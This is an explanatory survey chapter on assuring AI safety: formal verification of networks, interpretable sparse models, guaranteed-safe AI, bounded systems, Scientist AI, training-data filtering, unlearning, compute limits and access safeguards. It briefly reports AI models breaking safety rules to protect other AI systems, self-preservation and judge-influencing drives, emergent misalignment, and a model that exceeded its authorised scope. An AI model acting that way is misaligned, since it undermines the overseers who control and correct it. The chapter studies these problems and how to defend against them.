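The 300-ReLU networks that Katz and colleagues analysed in 2017 came from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft when to turn. Earlier tools had handled only very small networks, such as a single layer of 10 to 20 units. The researchers' program, Reluplex, extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve systems of linear inequalities. It assigns a value to every unit, lets some values temporarily break the ReLU rule, and repairs them one at a time. If it can repair them all, it has found an input that violates the specification. If it can show that no repair will work, the network meets the specification. It splits a ReLU into its two cases only occasionally, so it avoided most of the 2³⁰⁰ combinations.

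The researchers proved, for example, that a network would always output "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft was far enough away, and would never do so if it was close and on a collision course. These proofs were possible because the networks were small, each had only five inputs, and aviation engineers could define a safe answer in terms of those inputs.

The original analysis took from seconds to days per question, and some runs never finished. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three programs have now settled all 186 questions about these networks, with a limit of about two minutes per question. In 47 cases, the answer was an input that violated the property, so the tools can find unwanted behaviour that tests might have missed, as well as confirm that a network is safe.

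### What current tools can handle

The main track of the 2026 competition had 3,373 questions about 467 networks. The winning program, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108. Two people built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, mostly using Claude Opus 4.8. AI may therefore reduce the work of building verification tools as well as the work of writing proofs.

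The largest network, an image classifier called VGGNet16, has 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN settled all 18 questions about it. GPT-3, which dates from 2020, has nearly 1,300 times as many parameters. But the number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The same program settled only 123 of 200 questions about two vision transformers, which use the same general design as language models but have at most 76,000 parameters. The team that proposed these questions had removed the easiest ones, so this result understates what the program can do with such networks, but GPT-3 is more than two million times as large.

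Another program, ACT, reported proofs for all 200. But the proposers had also removed nearly every question with a known counterexample, so a false report of success would probably have gone undetected. ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere in the competition, and even the winner gave one. In the seL4 project, a proof assistant checked every step. The competition does not yet require programs to produce proofs that another program can check, though the organisers hope to require this eventually.

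The questions are also narrower than they may sound. For the vision transformers, a typical question is whether changing every colour value in a correctly labelled photo by up to 1/255 could change the label. A network could pass this test for one photo of a cat and mislabel the next. Nobody has a formal definition of a cat, so nobody can try to prove that the network recognises cats in general.

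One set of questions comes close to the problem of verifying a chatbot. It concerns two tiny networks that classify sentences, for instance to detect when users ask whether they are talking to a machine. A separate language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers. The researchers reworded each sentence in many ways, found the smallest box that contained the numbers for all the rewordings, and asked whether the network would classify every point in the box correctly. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 questions, and the answer was yes in 418 cases and no in 662. Even a yes is only a partial guarantee, because another rewording might fall outside the box, and the proof doesn't cover the language model, which does the harder part of the task.

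Network verification rules out unanticipated behaviour only of the kinds someone has specified, and only for the inputs they chose. A network can pass every such check and still be weakly emergent, because running it may be the only way to predict its other behaviour.

### The price of training for verification

Developers can also train a network so that it is easier to verify. Ladner and colleagues describe six image classifiers that researchers trained with some of the best current methods. They measured ordinary accuracy and certified accuracy, which is the share of test images that a network labels correctly and for which a tool can prove that no small change would alter the label. Two of the results are for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten categories:

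| Largest change to each colour value | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |

Networks trained without this constraint exceed 95% on CIFAR-10. Guaranteeing against changes of 8/255, about 3% of the full brightness range, therefore lowers accuracy by nearly 40 percentage points, and the guarantee holds for only about a third of the images. A wider network trained for the smaller change reached a higher ordinary accuracy of 85.4%, but its certified accuracy was only 60.3%, partly because the tool timed out on 14% of the images.

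In theory, developers can avoid this conflict. The textbook describes a result showing that they can approximate any suitable network with another for which interval propagation gives nearly exact answers, but the second network is likely to be exponentially larger.

For language models, the equivalent constraint may be wrong in principle. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) discusses training a model to have a small Lipschitz constant, K, which limits how much its output f can change when its input changes:

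|f(a) − f(b)| ≤ K × |a − b|

A small K makes proofs easier, but the paper reports that it lowers accuracy and gives guarantees only for minimal changes. This is unsurprising, since a single word, such as "not", often should change an answer completely. The paper also argues that a guarantee for all prompts is feasible only if the set of prompts has a compact description, such as a pattern that every prompt must fit.

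Developers could instead settle for a bound on the probability of a forbidden answer. If they draw a million prompts at random and none leads to a forbidden answer, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3 in a million, because (1 − 3/1,000,000)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. At a billion answers a day, that would still allow 3,000 forbidden ones. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a method for certifying that such events are rare. Engineers have long used related methods for control systems, but the paper describes adapting them to language models as an open challenge. Any such bound also depends on how the prompts are drawn, so it gives little assurance against an attacker, who does not choose prompts at random.

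### Models with most of their connections removed

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried to make language models understandable by removing most of their connections. They trained small models at OpenAI to predict Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each unit then has few connections, which discourages the model from spreading one concept over many units.

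The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a piece of text. For each task, they froze as many units as they could at their average values without making the model much worse. They call what remains a circuit. The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that were equally good at predicting code.

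The circuit for closing quotations has only nine connections. One unit responds to any quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. When the quotation is due to end, an attention head uses the first unit to locate the opening mark and copies the value of the second unit, which determines whether the closing mark is double or single.

A more complicated circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It computes the average number of opening brackets per token and compares this with a threshold. In a simplified version, a 10-token list with one opening bracket averages 0.1, a 10-token list with another list inside it has two opening brackets and averages 0.2, and a threshold of 0.15 separates them. But if the second list grows to 40 tokens, its average drops to 0.05, and the model will close only one bracket. Gao and colleagues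 predicted this failure from the circuit, and the model did fail on long lists, as did ordinary models of similar ability.

This is good evidence that reading a model can reveal unanticipated behaviour before it causes trouble. It also shows how weak emergence can disappear in one part of a system, because the averaging rule is a shortcut that lets people predict the model's answer without running the model. The rule was still a surprise, because training produced it and people found it afterwards.

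Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. If that ratio held for a model that cost $100 million to train, a sparse version would cost $10 billion to $100 billion. They think better methods could reduce the extra computing, but they do not expect sparse models ever to be as efficient as ordinary ones or to match the most capable models. They also found it hard to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

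Reading circuits also takes a lot of labour. The researchers spent about a day on each of the three circuits they studied closely, which were chosen because they looked simple. At that rate, 100,000 circuits would take about 450 person-years, 18 times as much as the seL4 project. No one knows how many circuits a large model contains. AI could probably do much of this reading. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) describes a procedure for explaining single weights and reports that it works for a substantial fraction of the nonzero ones, a far larger fraction than in ordinary models.

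Gao and colleagues acknowledge that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. If so, removing connections would not help, because the complexity would come from the task. Training a large sparse model to find this out would be expensive.

A less expensive option is to train a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with extra layers that translate between the two. In one test, the researchers switched the sparse model's unit for quotation marks from double to single and translated the change into the ordinary model, which became much more likely to produce a single mark. A test on a different task had a weaker effect. The researchers suggest using this method only for the subjects that matter most, such as deception. Developers could then keep their efficient model, but they would understand only the parts they had chosen to study.

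### Models that work through named concepts

Developers can also decide in advance which concepts a model will use. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh, Nguyen and colleagues trained a network to identify 200 species of bird. It first estimated 112 features that people had named, such as wing colour, then chose a species from those estimates alone. If it wrongly identified a wing as black, a person could correct the feature and see whether the answer changed. The network was about two percentage points less accurate than an ordinary one.

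Part of that good result may come from hidden information. When researchers train both stages together, the estimate for "black wing" can carry other clues about the species, so its name no longer fully describes it. Koh and colleagues also trained the stages separately, which leaves less room for these extra clues, and the loss of accuracy rose to about six points.

Birds suit this approach because ornithologists already have a list of useful features. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues extended it to language in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024). Their models roughly matched ordinary ones at sorting texts into categories. To write text, the model also needed unnamed units, since no list of concepts covers everything people might write about. The named concepts make part of the model's behaviour easier to predict and control, but the part that depends on the unnamed units is as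 hard to understand as before.

### Proofs that start from an explanation

People can misread a circuit. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) proposes a way to check their explanations. Gross and colleagues trained very small transformers to pick the largest of several numbers. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs, so a computer can prove the model's accuracy by trying them all. A shorter proof has to use some knowledge of how the model works.

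The explanation here is that the model attends mainly to the largest number and copies it. A verifier can then group inputs with the same largest number, work out the worst case for each group, and count only the groups in which the model is certain to be right. This gives a guaranteed minimum for the model's accuracy. If the explanation is wrong or leaves out something important, this minimum will be low. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a paper on how to judge accounts of a model's workings, recommends the method partly because it rewards explanations that are both accurate and simple.

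The main obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. Any simple explanation leaves out many small irregularities in the weights. Suppose there are 100 of them, and each can shift a result by up to 0.01 in either direction. If they are unrelated, they will mostly cancel out, and the total shift will be about 0.1. But a proof has to allow for all of them shifting the result in the same direction, for a total of 1.0. In a larger model, with more layers and more irregularities, the guaranteed accuracy could easily fall to zero even if the explanation is good. The researchers suggest that future work might replace worst-case proofs with estimates for typical cases, but these would not be guarantees.

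Later results have not gone far beyond this scale. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) studied networks that learn to combine two rearrangements of five objects, a task with 120 × 120 = 14,400 cases. Their proof ran three times as fast as trying every case, and it guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks they trained. Where the method works, it removes weak emergence from a whole task, because it shows that a short description predicts the model's answers. It leaves some behaviour unanticipated, because the guarantee does not identify the inputs in the other 5%.

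### Guaranteed safe AI

All these methods become harder as the network grows. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, who include Tegmark and Omohundro, set out a family of approaches in which the guarantee concerns what a system does to the world. They need three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world;
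- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a verifier, which produces a proof, open to inspection, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

Suppose an AI system operates the gates of a reservoir that overflows if the water level exceeds 100. According to the world model, rain and rivers raise the level by at most 8 an hour, and fully open gates lower it by 10 an hour. The specification is that the reservoir must never overflow. A neural network sets the gates to generate as much electricity as possible, but a few lines of ordinary code check the level every hour and, if it is 92 or more, take over and open the gates fully.

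If the level is below 92 at one check, it cannot reach 92 + 8 = 100 before the next. If it is between 92 and 100, the gates are open and the level falls by at least 2 an hour. A reservoir that starts below 100 therefore never overflows. This proof does not depend on any facts about the network, so it would hold even for a trillion-parameter network that nobody understood.

Most real proofs would be much harder, and Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to help write all three components. They also allow weaker versions, such as a limit on the probability of harm. In the reservoir example, the approach removes one kind of unanticipated behaviour from the system as a whole without removing weak emergence inside the network. Other surprises remain possible. For example, the network might learn to hold the level at 91, which would make the gates open and close all night.

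### Whether anyone can model the world well enough

The reservoir's guarantee would fail if a storm raised the water by 12 an hour, or if a gate jammed. Andrew Dickson argues more generally in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof is about symbols, and that people lack the models and measurements to make it a strong guarantee about the physical world. For example, no one can reliably calculate from a DNA sequence what the molecule would do in a human body, so no one can prove that a machine for making DNA will never produce anything harmful.

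Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can be incomplete, and that how much detail it needs depends on the specification and on where the system will be used. The reservoir model leaves out fish, electricity prices and nearly everything else without weakening the proof. A world model can also include uncertainty. For example, if the water rises faster than expected in one hour out of 10 million, the chance of this happening at least once in 30 years (about 263,000 hours) is at most 2.6%. A run-time monitor can switch the system to a simple backup when the world stops matching the model.

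This reply works well when harm depends on a few measurable quantities with known limits. It is less convincing for an assistant that gives advice, because the harm depends on what people do with the advice. A cautious world model would have to cover every plausible reaction, so the verifier would reject almost any message. The reservoir would have a similar problem if its designers allowed for unlimited rain, since no gate setting would be provably safe.

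A separate problem is that the specification may leave something out. Opening the gates fully could flood a village downstream, and the proof would still be valid because nobody had mentioned the village, which is another case of Rushby's missing property S. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a safety specification can be much narrower than a complete account of what people value, and that developers can begin in limited settings where they know which outcomes to avoid. Engineers have long experience of what goes wrong with reservoirs. For a general-purpose agent with internet access, even a list of the worst outcomes would be hard to complete, and each item would need a definition as precise as "above 100".

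The two sides are closer than they first appear. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that every guarantee depends on its world model, and Dickson's argument does not undermine proofs about software, where the model can be nearly exact. They disagree mainly about how many of the serious risks from AI lie in areas that people can model well.

### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds speculative research with public money, set up the Safeguarded AI programme under David Dalrymple to develop these ideas. One part of the programme was to create mathematical tools for writing world models, specifications and proofs, and another was to show that AI could use such tools to build systems with guarantees. DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025), a grant listing, gives a budget of £18 million for a single team to lead the machine-learning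 work in the second part.

The second part did not go ahead as planned. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that AI had improved faster than expected, so expanding the tools would be more useful than investing in specialised AI systems to use them. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, a page for applicants, lists the original call for proposals as cancelled. The decision was reasonable given how quickly general models have learned to write proofs, but it means the programme has not tested the boldest claim of guaranteed safe AI.

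The programme has so far worked mainly on the tools, which ARIA wants to turn into open infrastructure. Some teams are also working with industrial partners, including on ways to deliver more medicines on time. Dalrymple has since become a technical adviser, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* adds a second part to the programme for applications, such as software verification and hardware security. ARIA now plans to concentrate on cybersecurity. This is a sensible choice because much of what a security proof has to model is software, whose rules are already written down.

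## Limiting what a system can do

A bounded system is one whose abilities or effects stay within limits that someone has set in advance, even if nobody has specified how it works inside. It can still behave in ways its designers don't expect, but only within those limits. The reservoir's designers, for example, made sure that the water could not overflow, but never specified what the neural network at its gates would do.

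Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, list several ways to limit what an AI system can do. Developers can narrow its knowledge to one field, restrict the actions available to it, keep it from planning far ahead, or have a more trustworthy AI check what it proposes to do. For example, an email agent might have knowledge only of email, have no command for deleting messages, handle one message at a time, and need another AI's approval before it sends a reply. Each limit prevents some accidents but also rules out some uses.

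Developers of general models can throttle them instead. They can leave dangerous subjects out of the training data, try to remove knowledge of those subjects after training, use less computation for training, or restrict who may use the model.

### Systems that do one job

AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Its public database holds more than 200 million predicted structures, and two of its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Nobody wrote its rules for folding, and nobody can say exactly what it will output for a new protein without running it. But the output is always a set of atomic positions with confidence estimates. AlphaFold cannot delete email, because it has no connection to a mail server and its training never involved one.

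If each system can do only one task, a company with fifty different tasks would need fifty systems, each with its own data and maintenance. Many tasks also lack good data, whereas AlphaFold could learn from protein structures that biologists had spent decades measuring.

A narrow system can still go wrong within its task, as some of the ACAS Xu networks did. Narrow systems can also go wrong together, as the two book-pricing programs did, even though they could only set prices. Limiting each part therefore does not replace a limit on the whole, such as a maximum price.

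### A collection of separate services

A large enough collection of narrow systems might do nearly everything that people want from a general one. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed that advanced AI could take this form, and he called the narrow systems services. According to the entry *AI Services CAIS*, a service does a set task with limited resources and time, and produces limited results. One service might translate documents and another design circuits. Some would develop new services, so AI could improve rapidly without any single system rewriting itself.

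Drexler argued that engineers already build this way. A self-driving car that talks to its passengers has separate components for vision, planning and speech, and its makers can test each one. Separate training can also make the components better. Children rarely chase balls into the road, so a system trained only on driving might handle this badly, but a component that models human behaviour could learn about it from playgrounds.

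A service can know a great deal and still be limited in what it does. Translation requires broad knowledge of the world, and Drexler argues that a system can have this knowledge while its task remains translation. He acknowledged that critics expected the approach to have high development costs.

In an update four years later, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler wrote that he had imagined specialised systems for specialised services, whereas one language model can translate, summarise, answer medical questions and write code. He still thought that developers could give general models focused roles through fine-tuning and prompts. But a role is a weaker limit than specialised design. Given the right input, a general model acting as a translator may write malicious software, which a purpose-built translator cannot do. Players of the fantasy game AI Dungeon found that the right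 input could get its model to act outside its role.

Services that each have limits can also combine into a system that lacks them. Suppose one service writes a plan, a second writes code for the next step, a third runs the code, and a fourth compares the result with the goal and calls the first for a new plan. Each finishes within a minute, but the loop can run for years, and it pursues a goal as an agent would. Drexler himself warned that connected services might develop unintended, agent-like behaviour, and called for more research into how to avoid it. A counter that stopped the loop after a hundred rounds would limit how long it ran, provided no service could start another loop.

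Drexler expected general agents to offer buyers little that services could not. He underestimated how much people value not having to supervise the work. Someone who wants a program to earn money will pay for one that finds its own opportunities, even if a set of services could do every useful task involved. In his update, Drexler said he still knew of no persuasive argument for powerful single agents. But he acknowledged that language models had made general agents easier to build than he had expected, and that people would probably build them.

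### Cognitive emulation and bounded AI

Conjecture, an AI company in London, wanted to limit how a system reasons as well as what it does. Its *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) announced a plan to build "predictably boundable systems" as a step towards making AI share human aims. Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* describes a method in which developers train language models for specific, predictable tasks, use them sparingly, and assemble the system from components. They automate ordinary workflows first, then harder ones.

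The finished system should solve problems in a way that people can follow. *What is Conjecture's research agenda?*, a third-party summary, explains that the system would be "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". People have a fair idea of what a competent person can do in an afternoon, so they could roughly predict what such a system could do. AlphaZero, by contrast, learned for itself how to judge a position, and its method need not resemble any person's.

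Such a system would lack abilities that depend on inhuman ways of thinking, including much of what makes AI useful. It would also be hard to build, because people cannot fully describe their own reasoning, as the builders of Cyc and of hand-written chess programs found.

An AI system that faithfully copied human reasoning might still exceed human limits. Bengio and colleagues point out that AI systems can run as many copies, exchange information much faster than people can speak, and use tools that search far more possibilities than a person could.

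Outsiders have struggled to judge the plan because Conjecture withheld most technical details while other companies were racing to build more powerful systems. One reader of *Cognitive Emulation* objected that the work had little connection to other safety research, so it would matter only if Conjecture succeeded extraordinarily well. Another thought the approach was worth trying because it was so different.

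Under Bounded AI, an idea from 2025, designers would aim for a system that is capable enough to provide large benefits but lacks the combination of abilities that would let it cause a catastrophe. Such a system would not have to think like a person, and AlphaFold already seems to qualify. The designers would state limits on the system's effects inside its intended field, stricter limits on its effects outside that field, and how quickly people could stop it in each case.

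The region may not exist in every field. In computer security, owners who want to repair a weakness and attackers who want to exploit it use the same skill to find it. Medicine and psychotherapy have similar problems. Designers also have to understand a field well to know which effects to limit, so the method suits protein folding better than research on how to control advanced AI. And the ability to stop a system helps only if people notice the trouble in time, which is hard in an event like the Flash Crash, which took four and a half minutes.

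### A predictor without goals of its own

Yoshua Bengio proposes limiting a system's goals rather than its knowledge, in a design he calls Scientist AI. It would learn as much as possible about the world and estimate how likely things are, but it would not try to bring anything about. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue formally that training could produce such a system safely.

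They want to avoid what they call implicit agency, which is goal-directed behaviour that the designers did not specify. Ordinary training could produce it, since a model that predicts human writing may pick up human drives such as self-preservation, and a model rewarded for approval may learn to influence its judges. *AI Safety* (2026) suggests that imitation of human drives could explain why some models have broken safety rules to protect other AI systems, even though doing so did not help achieve the user's goal.

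The first part of the design separates claims from facts. A program labels nearly everything in the training data as something that somebody said. This turns "Hello!", which is neither true nor false, into "Yoshua Bengio said 'Hello!'", which can be true. The predictor then has to explain why people said these things, and one possible explanation is that they were right.

Suppose a supplier says that a software patch is safe. The predictor initially gives the patch a 90% chance of being safe. It estimates that suppliers call a safe patch safe 99% of the time, and a faulty one safe 80% of the time. The chance that this supplier would call the patch safe was therefore

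0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.971,

and the chance that the patch really is safe, given the supplier's statement, is

0.9 × 0.99 / 0.971 ≈ 0.918.

A model trained to imitate suppliers would learn to report the 97% figure, while Scientist AI should report the 92% figure. Its estimate could still be wrong, since it depends on the system's data and starting assumptions. Bengio and colleagues call the system honest if its answers don't depend on what it would gain from them.

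The second part of the design keeps the consequences of predictions out of training. Suppose a predictor forecasts a bank's failure, and the bank fails because customers read the forecast and withdraw their money. If developers rewarded the predictor for being right, they would encourage self-fulfilling forecasts. Under Bengio's rule, developers train only on a fixed set of data and may not choose between versions of the predictor based on what happened after release. They may include the bank's failure in the data for a later predictor as a fact to explain.

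Any action comes from separate code, called a scaffold, that people can inspect. The scaffold might propose to install the patch, and the predictor would then act as a guardrail by estimating the probability of a specified harm if the installation goes ahead (p₁) and if it does not (p₀). The guardrail blocks the action if the difference

ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₀ / (1 − p₀))

reaches a threshold. If the patch would raise the chance of an outage from 0.1% to 0.2%, the difference is about 0.69. It is also about 0.69 if the chance rises from one in three to one in two. The measure is therefore strict about small risks, which suits a power station better than a photo album.

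### Whether training could still produce a dangerous predictor

Training never reaches a perfect predictor, so Bengio and colleagues need to show that an imperfect one is unlikely to be dangerous. They group all possible predictors into bands with similar training loss. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the parameters are random. Let C be the largest factor by which training can increase that share within a band. At every stage of training,

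probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

The proof is that training can raise the dangerous share of any band to at most C × R, and the average share over all bands cannot exceed the largest share. If R were one in a trillion and C were a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a billion. Nobody can directly calculate C or R in practice.

Bengio and colleagues explain why R should be small by imagining a predictor that guards a mental-health chatbot. For the chatbot to gradually harm 100 healthy users, the predictor might have to misjudge 100 messages to each of them. If 1% of predictors would make any given one of these 10,000 errors, and the errors were independent, the share making all of them would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They present this as an illustration, and their theorem does not assume independence.

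However, errors in trained networks can share a cause, as they did in emergent misalignment. Broadly malicious behavior also spread there without anyone rewarding it, so training can accidentally enlarge a dangerous minority.

This evidence shows that C can be large in ordinary training. It doesn't refute the argument, because those models had learned to imitate people, including villains, and Scientist AI is supposed to avoid that. Bengio and colleagues propose searching for dangerous predictors within narrow bands of loss. The search could disprove the claim that R is small by finding many of them, but it could not prove the claim.

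The guardrail could also approve many small risks that add up. If each of 1,000 actions raised the log-odds of a disaster by 0.01, and the effects added, the total would be 10, which multiplies the odds by about 22,000. Bengio and colleagues therefore assume separately that the guardrail keeps the risk of the whole sequence acceptable, and suggest limiting the total risk the system can take over time. Someone also has to define the harm, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that writing a definition that withstands a powerful system's search for loopholes might amount to solving the whole problem of controlling AI.

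### What Scientist AI would cost and who would want it

The most obvious sacrifice is reinforcement learning that rewards a model for its effects on the world, which developers use to train agents. Bengio told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation that produces a podcast, that his approach only requires changing the training objective and how developers process the data. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), an announcement by the nonprofit where he is scientific director, goes further and claims there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety.

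These are still forecasts. The 2026 paper lists requirements for the program that would separate claims from facts but doesn't supply a finished one, and it leaves experiments to later work. Its argument for accuracy also assumes that computing power and data can grow without limit. A predictor might become more accurate as it becomes more honest, as LawZero expects, and still be worse than a conventional model that cost the same to train.

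Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for the podcast, says the biggest practical objection until recently was that people want agents, and Scientist AI isn't one. Bengio now believes that developers can turn the predictor into a capable agent without losing its safety. Critics reply that conventional models are improving so quickly, and cost so much to match, that Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter.

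Turning the predictor into an agent also brings back the problem that a system made of limited parts may not itself be limited. A scaffold could repeatedly ask the predictor which action is most likely to achieve a goal, then take that action. The combined system would then have goals even though the predictor has none. The formal argument covers only hidden goals in a single predictor. Bengio and colleagues leave out deliberate misuse, honest mistakes, agents built around the predictor, and groups of predictors that interact.

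The guardrail may therefore be the more practical product. Companies could keep their agents and have Scientist AI check the actions they propose. *AI Safety* recommends combining these checks with independent verification and operational controls, so that the whole system's safety would not depend on one prediction. Scientist AI would then address one important kind of unanticipated behaviour, the pursuit of goals nobody specified. Like "guaranteed safe" designs, it would not remove weak emergence inside the network.

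### Leaving subjects out of the training data

A model cannot easily learn virology if its training data contains none. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance*. They searched the training data for terms associated with biological threats, used a small trained model to classify the matching documents, and removed the relevant ones. They then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch.

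The filtered models scored close to chance on questions used as a proxy for dangerous biological knowledge, and showed no measurable loss of unrelated abilities. Filtering took less than 1% of the total training computation. Its effect lasted much longer than that of removing knowledge after training, although it was not permanent. But the models could still use dangerous information given in a prompt, so filtering protects less when a model can search the web.

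Filters have to judge an enormous number of documents with little computation for each, so they miss some harmful documents and remove some harmless ones. Chen and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, filtered material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of training data. On multiple-choice questions where guessing would give 25%, the score fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. The margin above chance shrank from 8.7 points to 5.8, so the model lost about a third of its measured knowledge. General abilities did not fall noticeably.

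Removing whole documents wastes harmless text, since a long article may contain only one dangerous paragraph. In *Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering* (2026), Rathi and Radford removed individual tokens, using medicine as a harmless test topic. For the same loss of medical ability, this did less damage to other abilities than removing documents. Removing tokens also became more effective as models grew. Their largest filtered model was only as good at medical text as an ordinary model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation.

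The developer must choose which subjects to filter out of the training data before an expensive training run, and cannot easily change the choice afterwards. Removing medicine would make a model much less useful to doctors. Filtering is also hard to apply to abilities that draw on many subjects. Deception appears in novels, histories and court reports, so nobody can remove the documents that teach it. A model that knew nothing about deception would also be bad at recognising fraud.

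### Removing knowledge after training

Unlearning tries to remove an ability from a finished model, which avoids the cost of training a new one. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) describe one method in *The WMDP Benchmark*. It continues training with a loss that has two parts:

loss = ‖h(f) − cu‖² + α‖h(r) − h₀(r)‖²

Here f is a text about the unwanted subject, r is an ordinary text, h is the model's activations at one layer, and h₀ is the original model's activations at that layer. The first term pushes the activations for f towards a fixed random direction u, scaled by c, so that they contain nothing useful for later layers. The second term keeps the activations for r close to the original model's, and α sets the weight of this term.

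Li and colleagues tested the method on a model with 7 billion parameters. Its score on questions related to biological weapons fell from 63.7% to 31.2%, where guessing would give 25%. Its average score on a general exam fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%, but that average includes much larger drops in the related subjects of virology and computer security, where nurses and network administrators might reasonably ask ordinary questions.

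Unlearning often hides knowledge more than it erases it, and later research found that further training can restore much of it. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) developed a more durable version in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They used the unlearned model to teach a partly randomised copy of itself, so the copy learned the behaviour without inheriting all the hidden knowledge. This took 60–80% of the computation needed to train a new model on perfectly filtered data. At that rate, durable removal from a model that cost $100 million to train would cost $60–80 million, though their experiments used far smaller models.

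### Spending less computation

A developer can also limit everything a model learns by limiting the computation that goes into training it. Training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found that about 20 tokens per parameter makes good use of a fixed budget. With a limit of 10²⁵ operations,

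6 × N × 20N = 10²⁵,

so N is about 290 billion parameters and D is about 5.8 trillion tokens.

A limit on training computation is easy to state and fairly easy to measure, and it saves the developer money. But it restricts useful abilities, such as giving medical advice, as much as harmful ones, such as carrying out cyberattacks. It also doesn't show which abilities a model will have, since two models trained with the same amount of computation can differ widely if one learned mostly from novels and the other from computer code.

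A fixed limit on training computation also becomes less restrictive over time. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halves roughly every eight months. At that rate, after two years the same limit would allow performance that had previously needed eight times as much computation. In 2020, a limit set between the computation used to train the 13-billion-parameter and 175-billion-parameter versions of GPT-3 would have prevented reliable three-digit addition, which much smaller models can do now.

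A limit on training also does not cover what happens afterwards. A model may solve harder problems if it computes for longer before it answers. The attack on Hugging Face suggested that many copies working together may also achieve what one could not.

### Keeping abilities from most users

Developers who want to keep an ability but control its use can leave the model intact and restrict access. They may check customers' identities, limit the tools available to the model, or add classifiers, which are smaller models that screen for forbidden requests and answers. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic tested classifiers on 10,000 artificial attempts to get forbidden information from a model. The classifiers reduced the success rate from 86% to 4.4%.

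The classifiers increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. They also made it refuse an additional 0.38% of ordinary requests, which would mean 3.8 million more refusals a day for a service that receives a billion such requests.

In June 2026, Anthropic released one model as both Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, with different safeguards. In the joint system card, which describes its safety tests, Anthropic warned that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". But it judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. Using one model for both products spared Anthropic the expense of training a weaker one, but it means that Fable's limits depend on its safeguards rather than on any lack of ability in the underlying model.

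OpenAI made a similar choice with GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September 2026, in *Path to Astra*, it classified Astra as its first model to reach the Critical level of cyber capability under its own safety rules. It limited the full cyber functions to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests, so security companies outside the group lose legitimate uses too. OpenAI also paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks that summer and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. The idle computers and the customers OpenAI turned away are both costs, but the cost of the lost customers is harder to estimate.

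OpenAI gave up more with GPT-6.1 Astra when it dropped a public release planned for October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). OpenAI had already paid to train the model and would have to wait for any income from it. Restricting a few subjects would not have solved the problem, because an agent can exceed its authority on almost any task.

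Restricted release also doesn't limit what a model does before release. For example, the Hugging Face attack came from OpenAI's own tests. Filtering or a smaller training run would have affected the model itself, wherever it ran. Access rules restrict only customers, so the developer also needs partitioning and monitoring to protect the public from its own experiments.

### Why a weaker model can still surprise people

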